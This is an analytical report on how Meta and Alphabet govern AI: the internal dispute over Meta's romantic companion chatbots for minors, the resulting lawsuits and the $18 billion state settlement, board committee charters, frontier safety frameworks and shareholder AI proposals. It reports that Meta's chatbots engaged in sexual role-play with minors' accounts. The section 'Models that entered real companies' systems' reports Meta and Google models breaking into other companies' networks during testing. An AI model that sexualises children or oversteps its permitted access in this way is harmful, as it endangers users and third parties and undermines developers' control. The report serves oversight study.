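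Some of the records became public in a court filing on January 26, 2026, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story carried by DZRH News. They date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing the companion chatbots. That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, and wrote that such a product was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

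Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on that point. An employee wrote in a February message that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance and to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he thought that overall Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of choice and non-censorship.

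The messages about parental controls are more damaging. In March 2024 one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The two also discussed work on romance chatbots that people under 18 would be able to use.

Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. In an email, he worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and he predicted a public backlash.

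These messages are strong evidence that senior safety staff objected. The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, since he wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. An employee might have misunderstood his view, or used his name to end an argument.

The messages alone can't prove Torrez's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected reasonable protections for children. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg opposing explicit chatbots for younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it doesn't address the March messages about parental controls. The jury that later ruled against Meta in this case was deciding whether the company had broken the law, so its verdict doesn't establish who at Meta approved the chatbots.

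Even under Meta's interpretation, the heads of child safety policy and global safety could only make recommendations, and Zuckerberg, the chief executive, settled the dispute. Anyone who still disagreed would have had to go to the board, which he chairs.

### Which pressures came before each change?

The table lists the main pressures on Meta and the next publicly known product change related to each. These changes may have had other causes.

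| Date | Pressure | Next known change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | Safety staff object to romantic characters and ask for parental controls | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters on October 17, 2025 | About 19 months |
| April 2025 | The Wall Street Journal tests the chatbots and finds sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors | Meta stops those accounts from using its main assistant for sexual role-play | Before the article appeared |
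| Early August 2025 | Reuters asks about the internal standards | Meta removes the passages on romance with children | Less than two weeks |
| August 14–25, 2025 | Reuters publishes, Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry, and 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | On August 29, Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | 15 days after the report |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information on companion chatbots from Meta, Alphabet and others, and Senator Edward Markey writes to Meta | Meta announces the parental controls on October 17 | About five weeks |
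| November 7, 2025 | New Mexico wins access to Meta's chatbot records | Meta announces in January 2026 that it will remove teenagers' access to AI characters | About 11 weeks |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and California find against Meta | No chatbot change publicly linked to the verdicts | – |
| May 27, 2026 | Shareholders vote on proposals about chatbots and child safety | None known | – |
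| August 18, 2026 | Four states' case over Facebook and Instagram goes to trial | Meta agrees on August 26 to new limits for teenagers on both apps | Eight days, but almost three years after the states sued |
| November 17, 2026 | A shareholder sues Zuckerberg and other directors and executives | None known | – |

The evidence that outside pressure caused a change is strongest for the Reuters questions, because Meta said it removed the passages after receiving the questions. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) describes the next step, which came while senators and attorneys general were also pressing the company, so it isn't possible to say which of them mattered most. But the senators and attorneys general were reacting to the Reuters story, so the press deserves some credit for the political pressure too.

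Comparing the delays also overstates how much more effective the press was than Meta's own staff, because Meta could delete a few passages from a document in an afternoon, while parental controls take months to build. Still, the company released the companions without parental controls and waited more than a year to announce any. If engineering had been the only obstacle, Meta could have kept teenagers out until the controls were ready, which is roughly what it did in January 2026.

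The most restrictive change was removing teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready, although they could still use the Meta AI assistant. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Markey had urged the company "again" to keep minors off its chatbots entirely. Meta announced the change a few days before New Mexico's filing became public and shortly before the trial. The timing suggests that the case played a part, but Meta was also still working on the parental controls and may have wanted to finish them first.

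The outsiders who had an effect needed information that Meta had kept private. Reuters needed a leaked document, and Torrez needed a court order. Shareholders voting in May 2026 could rely on what journalists and prosecutors had published, but by then Meta had changed both the rules and teenagers' access.

### What is known about the board's part

If the messages are accurate, at least one director, Zuckerberg, took part in the decisions. The published accounts of the standards and the New Mexico filing don't show whether the other directors knew. They may have discussed romantic chatbots and parental controls in 2024, or they may have learned of the rules from the news in August 2025. Board minutes are normally private, and New Mexico's lawyers chose the documents in the filing to support their case, so the lack of any mention of the board is weak evidence either way.

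If nobody told the directors, objections from some of Meta's most senior safety staff did not reach the people responsible for supervising its chief executive. If somebody did tell them, they either accepted Zuckerberg's decision or failed to change it. No public account describes the independent directors ordering any of the changes in the table or investigating how Meta approved the standards.

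After August 14, 2025, the directors could no longer plausibly have been unaware of the issue. Whether they did enough about risks to children is now before the courts in the shareholder suit filed in November 2026.

### The verdicts and the states' trial

Meta's large payments over child safety mainly concern social media, not chatbots. The plaintiffs say that features such as endless scrolling, notifications and counts of "likes" encourage compulsive use, and that Meta does too little to protect children from adults who prey on them.

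Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. On March 24, a Santa Fe jury in Torrez's case found that the company had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. That case is separate from the one over Cambridge Analytica.

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Alphabet's YouTube negligent in a suit brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. During the trial Google's lawyer had argued that YouTube is not social media and that the plaintiff did not have an addiction, according to a headline in Fortune. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

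The Los Angeles award was tiny for companies of this size, but the case was a test for many others. Individuals and school districts have brought thousands of similar suits, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). For illustration, awards of $4.2 million in 2,000 cases would cost Meta $8.4 billion, though many plaintiffs may lose or settle for much less.

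The states' case was a bigger immediate threat. A group of 29 states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in Oakland, on August 18, 2026. The states claimed that Meta had deliberately designed its apps to encourage compulsive use by young people, according to The Star's *Meta stares down trillion-dollar threat as landmark social media trial begins* (2026).

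Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told the court that children's mental health is an issue the company "takes seriously and tries to act on". ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026) contrasted this with a report by former employee Arturo Béjar and four campaign groups, which examined 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers and found that 60% were unavailable or did not work as advertised. Meta called the report misleading. The groups are critics of the company, but their finding is a reason for caution about the chatbot changes too, because an announced safeguard may not work.

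### The settlement with the states

Meta settled eight days after the trial opened. Meta (2026) listed 52 attorneys general as parties to the agreement, from 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico, which had already won its own trial, did not join. Neither did Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. The agreement needed a court's approval.

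Under the agreement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. The apps also block them by default between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours. Direct messages are exempt from these limits. An independent auditor will test whether Meta complies and report to the states every year for five years.

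Meta's published list of measures includes nothing specific to chatbots. Meta chose and announced its chatbot changes itself, and it could relax them without asking the states unless some other law or order prevents it. By contrast, most of the new terms for Facebook and Instagram last ten years, and an outsider will check them. The time limit and night block initially last five years.

Published figures for the settlement differ:

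- **$16.68 billion** is the maximum that Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn*, took from court papers.
- **$17 billion** is the total in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).
- **$17.1 billion** is the maximum for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).
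- **About $18 billion** is Meta's figure in its August announcement.
- **$18.59 billion** is the maximum in a later Meta filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited by Libbey (2026), in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*.

Some of the difference probably comes from counting different groups of states. All of these figures include money that Meta may never have to pay. By Meta's August account, about $12.7 billion was certain once the court approved the deal. Meta would owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopted a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and paid a matching sum.

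This condition gives Meta mixed incentives. If YouTube and TikTok refuse, Meta saves $5.3 billion but has to restrict teenagers' use while two of its main competitors do not. If they agree, Meta pays more and its own limits become stricter, but it is less likely to lose teenagers to them. Meta publicly urged both to join. YouTube's decision gives Alphabet's management some influence over how much Meta pays and how strict its limits become.

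### Who pays?

Meta pays the states, so its shareholders bear the cost through lower share value. If the total reaches $18.59 billion, Zuckerberg, who holds a 13.4% stake, would bear about $2.5 billion and the other shareholders $16.1 billion.

The payments are spread over ten years. If they were equal, the maximum of $18.59 billion would come to about $1.86 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Meta brings in the full $18.59 billion in less than four weeks.

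Meta expected to record about $10 billion of the cost in that quarter. Under American accounting rules, a company records a legal loss once it is probable and can be estimated, so the total probably left out the payments that depend on YouTube and TikTok. Meta had also recorded $2.4 billion of legal charges in the previous quarter, but did not say in its results which cases they were for.

Meta reported that its quarterly operating profit fell 37%, from $20.5 billion to $13.0 billion. Without the $10 billion charge for the settlement, it would have risen to about $23 billion. Shareholders could therefore treat the settlement as a single bad quarter in a growing business, which may help explain why the share price reacted so little.

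The published terms do not require any executive or director to pay personally. Meta's executives had already received above-standard bonuses for 2025, the year the chatbot standards became public. The people who approved the standards have so far faced no publicly known financial penalty for doing so.

The states receive the money, including at least $1.5 billion for California, and can spend it on young people's online safety or other priorities. Families who say Facebook or Instagram harmed their children still have to bring their own cases.

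Families who sue over chatbots may have a stronger argument than those who sue over posts. American law generally protects a company from liability for what its users write, but a chatbot's messages come from the company's own product. When Reuters asked about Meta's standards, Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said that the legal answers were not yet known, but that producing troubling material was morally and technically different from allowing a user to post it.

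## What do the boards oversee, and who decides on a model's release?

Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) took effect on May 30, 2024, more than a year before Reuters published the chatbot standards. Under the charter, the committee helped the board oversee product compliance, including youth well-being and "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". The directors therefore had an obvious place to discuss romantic chatbots for teenagers, though it isn't publicly known whether anyone raised the subject there.

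Meta and Alphabet have both reorganised their committees since then. No committee charter at either company requires the committee to approve an AI model before release, and executives make that decision. For the most dangerous capabilities, they follow their company's safety framework, a set of published rules that specify which safeguards a model's capabilities call for and who decides on its release.

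### The committees and their members

A board committee is a small group of directors who examine a subject in more detail than the full board can. The table lists the committees most relevant to AI and their members after the 2026 annual meetings.

| Committee | Members | Meetings in 2025 | Relevant duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: Risk and Compliance | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | 1, from October | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks |
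| Alphabet: Audit | The same three | 13 | Finance, infrastructure and reliability |
| Meta: Audit & Privacy | Nancy Killefer (chair), Peggy Alford, John Arnold | 5, from June | Privacy and product compliance, including generative AI |
| Meta: Risk & Strategy | Charles Songhurst (chair), Marc Andreessen, John Arnold, Dana White | 2, from June | Technology strategy and the balance between growth and risk |
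| Meta: Audit & Risk Oversight | Disbanded | 6, until June | Accounts, auditors and some risks |
| Meta: Privacy & Product Compliance | Disbanded | 3, until June | Privacy, youth well-being and AI |

Alphabet agreed to create its Risk and Compliance Committee when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations. The committee met only once in 2025, but the board had adopted its charter with just ten weeks left in the year. The committee must meet at least four times in a full year.

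In a letter to shareholders, Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, linked the new committee to the "unique issues" of generative AI. But the charter on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page doesn't mention AI. The committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk can contact it directly. Its job is to assist the board, though, and nothing in the charter lets it stop a product or requires managers to report a dangerous model to it.

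The three members also have a lot of other work. They make up the whole audit committee, and Ferguson chairs both committees. Washington also chairs the pay committee and works full-time as president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* warned that too many committees can "stretch board members thin". But its author had found a separate risk committee useful at another company, where the directors understood a legal threat faster than the managers did and discussions of risk no longer competed with financial business for time.

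In 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other shareholders asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. They complained that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties, and said that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had assigned AI oversight to a board committee. Alphabet replied that its full board regularly discusses AI strategy and that the new committee covers AI risks "as needed". It also said that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change.

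This reply is partly persuasive, because AI affects almost everything Alphabet sells, and if three directors took charge of it, the other seven might pay less attention. But the board meets eight times a year and also has to deal with lawsuits, acquisitions and enormous construction budgets. Three of its ten directors are the founders and the chief executive, whose decisions the board is supposed to check. A committee of independent directors can question managers without those three in the room.

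Alphabet also cited its board's "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". Hennessy, a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, whose laboratory uses AI to design enzymes, have such knowledge, but both sit on the committee that nominates directors, not the one that oversees risk. Chávez, who has a master's degree in computer science, is the risk committee's clearest technical expert.

### Meta's new committees

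Meta replaced its two older committees in June 2025, two months before the Reuters story. The *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) covered the accounts and "certain risk exposures". The new Audit & Privacy Committee took over the accounts, privacy and product compliance. The *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) lists generative AI, cybersecurity and youth well-being under product compliance, so Meta's directors have a clearer written responsibility for AI than Alphabet's.

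But the new charter, like the old one, treats AI as a matter of compliance, which usually means checking whether products follow the relevant rules. Such a check might not have caught the problem with Meta's chatbots, because a chatbot that flirted with a child could have complied with the standards that Meta's own legal and policy staff had approved.

Alford and Arnold were due to join the committee in May 2026, when two other directors left. Alford was finance chief of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation and also chairs the committee that alone can recommend members for this one. Killefer, who chairs this committee, is a former senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey.

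Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) assigns the other new committee to review major technology and product plans and advise the board on balancing growth against risk. The charter mentions neither AI nor release decisions. One member, Andreessen, runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In a 2023 essay, he argued that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". That view makes him unlikely to press for a delay, though he could still ask managers hard questions.

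In his April 2026 letter, Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote that the board had overseen management's work on young people's well-being. The letter did not mention chatbots, although the standards had become public eight months earlier.

Meta's directors have much stronger powers over privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Federal Trade Commission imposed a privacy programme on the company that the Audit & Privacy Committee must supervise. Every quarter, managers must brief the committee on privacy risks, and the committee must meet an outside assessor without managers present. Only a majority of the committee can remove the assessor or the employees in charge of the programme, so managers can't easily silence the people who report privacy problems to the directors.

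The charter's privacy safeguards have no equivalent for AI. At least once a year, the committee must review the company's general programme for obeying the law, but no outside assessor reports to it on AI, and nobody responsible for AI safety has similar protection from dismissal. Quarterly meetings make it much harder for directors to remain unaware of a serious problem, though they don't guarantee good privacy decisions.

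### How Google DeepMind approves a model

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of its rules for severe risks, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. These levels cover help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and models that greatly speed up AI research or escape human control.

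The approval process works roughly as follows:

1. During development, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it has time to prepare.
2. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates further and judges whether the model has reached the critical level. Outside experts may advise, but they don't decide.
3. If it has, staff strengthen the safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
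4. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.
5. After release, the company monitors how people use the model and may revise the safety case.

Outsiders used to have a better idea of who approved a model's release. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named three internal bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council. Both men work for Alphabet's management. Version 3.0 replaced the three names with "appropriate governance function", according to *Evaluating AI Providers'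 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Version 3.0 also did not commit the company to telling Alphabet's board when a model reached a critical level. The company said it aimed to inform government authorities if such a model posed a material risk to public safety, so under the written policy a government could learn about a dangerous model before Alphabet's independent directors did.

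Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest adds a section on governance and, in some areas, "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) described in an addition to its post about version 3.0. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, welcomed the new levels and stronger security, but found the governance section "thin" and concluded that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

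Sergey Brin, an Alphabet director, has been much closer to these decisions than the formal process suggests. He returned to work on Gemini in 2023, although he holds no executive office. The Verge reported that in a February 2025 memo to staff, he complained that Google kept building "nanny products" full of filters. The memo doesn't show that he influenced any particular release. But the staff who judge Gemini's safeguards know that one of the company's two most powerful shareholders wants fewer restrictions, and a board committee that wanted a delay might have to argue with him.

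### How Meta approves a model

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It updated the framework in April 2026, when it tested Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, under the new version, named the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The process described here is from the 2025 version, which is the one Stelling and colleagues evaluated.

Meta begins with disasters that it wants to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Its staff, with some outside experts, work out how an AI model might help to cause each one. One example is a fully automated attack on a large company's well-protected computer network. Meta then tests whether its model could make such an attack possible and assigns the model one of three risk levels:

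- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters. Meta stops development and restricts access to a few experts.
- **High:** the model would help significantly, but not enough to make the disaster possible. Meta doesn't release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.
- **Moderate:** the model would not help significantly. Meta can release it with suitable safeguards.

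The research or product team reviews the remaining risk, with reviewers from other departments if needed. A leadership team then approves the release, requests more tests or requires more safeguards. Meta did not name this team's members or give the board a part in the decision. If its members disagreed, Zuckerberg would probably decide, as he reportedly did with parental controls for chatbots.

Meta's promise to stop development is firmer than Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50% for its policy on halting development, a score that only three other developers matched. But the word "uniquely" weakens the promise, because Meta's model might no longer count as critical if a competitor had already released one with the same dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also let the company consider how much risk a model added to what competitors' models already posed. Each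 company could then cite the other's release to justify its own.

Alphabet's and Meta's directors could still overrule a release, but only if someone tells them about it in time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out its board's powers more explicitly. A safety committee of the board can demand reports and review management's decisions, and the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary.

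### Releases outside the safety frameworks

The frameworks are designed for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a weapon. A chatbot that flirts with a 13-year-old could therefore pass every test in Meta's 2025 framework. Staff approve most AI features through ordinary product reviews rather than these frameworks.

At Google, specialists in privacy, security, user safety and human rights take part in these reviews. One internal team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which it tried to make AI products misbehave. Alphabet gave this information while opposing a shareholder proposal on misinformation. It shows that Google does a lot of testing, but not how often a bad result delayed a launch.

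NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have software handle up to 90% of its privacy and social risk assessments, with product teams often getting an immediate decision after filling in a questionnaire. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. This could free reviewers to focus on the hardest cases. It also gives product teams more influence, because their answers help determine whether a person reviews the product.

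### An evaluation of twelve frameworks

The evaluation by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of what developers have promised. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes stricter management of AI risks, and compared the twelve developers that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve.

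They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On almost every criterion, each developer received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully its framework addressed it. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". They weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

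| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 27% | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 12% | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| **Total** | **20%** | **21%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** |

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind means very little because each score depends heavily on judgment. The authors disclose that they helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other evidence of what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

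Both companies scored below the median on governance. Weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk analysis, for which developers can reasonably say that nobody yet has good methods, because banks and nuclear operators have had board committees and clear lines of responsibility for decades. A developer that copied the best governance rule from each of its competitors would score 75%.

Only three of the twelve developers assessed were credited with board-level risk committee oversight. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on this criterion, but Anthropic scored only 25% because its board received safety reports without having a dedicated risk committee. The other nine, including Google DeepMind and Meta, scored 10% or less.

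The evaluation covers only the text of the frameworks, so Meta got little or no credit for a board committee with generative AI in its charter. Alphabet's directors may likewise receive regular safety briefings that Google DeepMind doesn't mention. The low scores therefore show only that the companies haven't publicly committed to informing their boards. The boards may be informed without such a commitment, but it matters most when managers would prefer to withhold information.

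Several scores are also out of date. Google DeepMind's 12% is for version 3.0 of its framework, and the framework's new governance section might raise that score somewhat. The paper notes that Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

### What Europe asks of boards

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A code of practice published in July 2025, which companies can choose whether to sign, describes one way to meet them.

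Under the code, a signatory should assign oversight of severe risks to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. At least one senior executive who does not run the business activities that create these risks should monitor them. The company should give these people enough staff, money and access to information, and arrange internal or external checks on their work.

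Google signed the code. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee would be a natural choice for the oversight role, although its charter doesn't mention AI or the safety framework. An internal council of executives would be a weaker choice because its members depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can try to show compliance in other ways. Its Audit & Privacy Committee already comes fairly close to what the code describes, so the governance terms alone would probably not have required a major change.

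Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking these parts of the Act. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12.1 billion for Alphabet and $6.0 billion for Meta. California also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than three minutes of Meta's revenue.

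### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without the safety report that normally accompanies a major model. In 2023, the company had promised the White House to publish such reports for significant new models. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still "experimental" and that the documentation would come when the model became generally available, but it was already offering the model to the public, including free users.

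About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, a document on how a model works and how it performed in tests. Outside experts complained that it contained too little about safety. A fuller report later disclosed that the model had crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments.

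The late report doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests or released a dangerous model. The framework didn't require a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model had not reached a critical level. But the episode exposed a weakness in the process, since a safety case must be approved before "general availability" and Google decides when to use that label. If Google first released a more dangerous model to millions of people as an experiment, it could argue that approval was not yet required.

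No public account describes Alphabet's board asking why the documentation was late. A year later, the board cited the company's model cards and technical reports among its reasons for opposing the proposal to add AI to a committee's charter. Google's practice may well have improved by then. Alphabet said its safety evaluations of Gemini 3, its next major model, were its most comprehensive yet, and that it worked with outside testers such as Apollo Research. Even so, shareholders could reasonably doubt that voluntary reports were a good substitute for a written duty.

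### Models that entered real companies' systems

In 2026 Meta and Google both confirmed that their AI models had entered real companies' computer systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

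Approval before release could not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing. A developer also needs rules about which systems a model can reach while staff are still testing what it can do. Meta's 2025 framework treats an automated attack on a company's network as a possible catastrophe only if the network is large and well protected. Getting into another company's systems during a test doesn't show that a model could carry out such an attack, but it gives directors good reason to ask how close the model is.

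Both boards had a committee whose duties covered the problem. The charter of Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee includes cybersecurity and generative AI, and Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee is responsible for legal and operational risks. Neither charter sets a deadline for telling the directors about an incident. The European code gives signatories five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, though a breach during testing might not always qualify.

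Neither board appears to have said publicly when it learned of the incidents, whether it investigated them, or whether it changed the rules for testing. The directors may have investigated and changed the rules privately. Alphabet's committee has access to every record and employee, so it could have investigated thoroughly without announcing it. The companies' next proxy statements, due in spring 2027, should at least disclose how often the committees met in 2026.

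## Can shareholders change AI policy by voting?

No AI proposal passed at Alphabet or Meta between 2024 and 2026. The founders had enough votes to defeat every one, but most outside shareholders appear to have voted against the proposals too. The same outside shareholders voted overwhelmingly for proposals to take away the founders' extra votes, so loyalty to the founders doesn't explain why they rejected the AI proposals.

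### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, lets shareholders put a proposal in a company's own voting documents under Rule 14a-8. A shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Each shareholder can submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words. The shares must carry a vote on the proposal, so someone who owns only Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares can't submit one. Alphabet pays employees in Class C shares, so this excludes employees who own no other Alphabet stock.

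The company must print the proposal unless the rule allows it to be excluded, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025) explains. For example, a company can exclude a proposal that interferes with its ordinary business or asks for something it has already largely done. If the proposal stays in, the board prints its reply next to the proposal and recommends how to vote.

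At Alphabet, a proposal needs a majority of the votes present to pass, and abstentions count against it. If a shareholder signs the voting form but leaves the answers blank, Alphabet counts the shares as following the board's recommendation. Proposals for the 2027 meeting must reach the company by December 25, 2026.

Shareholder proposals rarely pass. In 2025, shareholders of the 150 largest Silicon Valley companies voted on 67 proposals and passed two, according to Fenwick, a law firm. At the large companies in the S&P 100 index, shareholders passed one of 204. Most people who file a proposal therefore hope for a large minority vote that will embarrass the board or persuade it to negotiate.

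### What the AI proposals asked for

In 2024 the asset manager Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of the vote that year, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). These averages include the founders' votes. Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that sells research and voting recommendations to fund managers.

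Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the voting results for four AI proposals. A proposal for a human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising received 14.3% of the vote, one for a report on AI training data received 12.3%, and one for a report on discrimination by generative AI received 0.5%. A shareholder presented the fourth proposal, on preloading AI apps on Android phones, at the meeting, but it was not in the voting documents. It received 342 votes out of 12.5 billion.

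In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, revived the training data proposal, asking Alphabet to assess the risks of using personal, copyrighted or confidential information to develop AI. The board replied that the company already records the origin of its models' training data, and that since 2023 publishers have been able to keep their sites out of Google's AI training.

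Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about AI-generated falsehoods. The firm cited lawsuits against Google and a finding by the ratings company NewsGuard that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Alphabet's board acknowledged that its models sometimes make mistakes but said that testing, filters and invisible watermarks already addressed the problem.

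Inspire Investing, which filed the proposal on water use, asked how Alphabet's policies served the company's duty to maximise shareholder value and told it to avoid "non-fiduciary metrics". The board said another report would be duplicative. In the fourth AI proposal, the United Church of Canada's pension plan and others asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter.

Meta's shareholders voted on the training data proposal too, and on one for a data protection impact assessment (a formal study of privacy risks) of the company's AI chatbots. A third proposal was for a report on linking executive pay to child safety. Meta's board opposed all three.

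The table shows the official 2026 results and the estimated outside vote, which leaves out the shares that carry ten votes each. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The Meta figures come from applying the same method to the totals Meta filed after its meeting. The table includes the climate proposals because they concerned the energy AI data centres use.

| Company | Proposal | Official vote | Estimated outside vote |
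|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet | Data privacy and government customers | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Training data | 10.1% | 32.6% |
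| Meta | Climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.2% |
| Meta | Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Meta | Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta | One vote per share | 26.4% | 84.9% |

Investors don't seem to have lost interest in AI between 2025 and 2026. Average support fell, but support for the proposals that came back hardly changed. Support for the training data proposal fell by 0.1 percentage points at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta. At Amazon, support for a report on data centres and climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. The average fell partly because the new proposals were less popular, including one for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon that won 0.001% support.

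The fall from 2024 to 2025 was much larger and probably reflects a wider change. Joseph Hong found in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* that support for AI proposals fell along with support for environmental and social proposals in general, though mostly less sharply. Hong works for ISS, Glass Lewis's main competitor, and counted many more companies.

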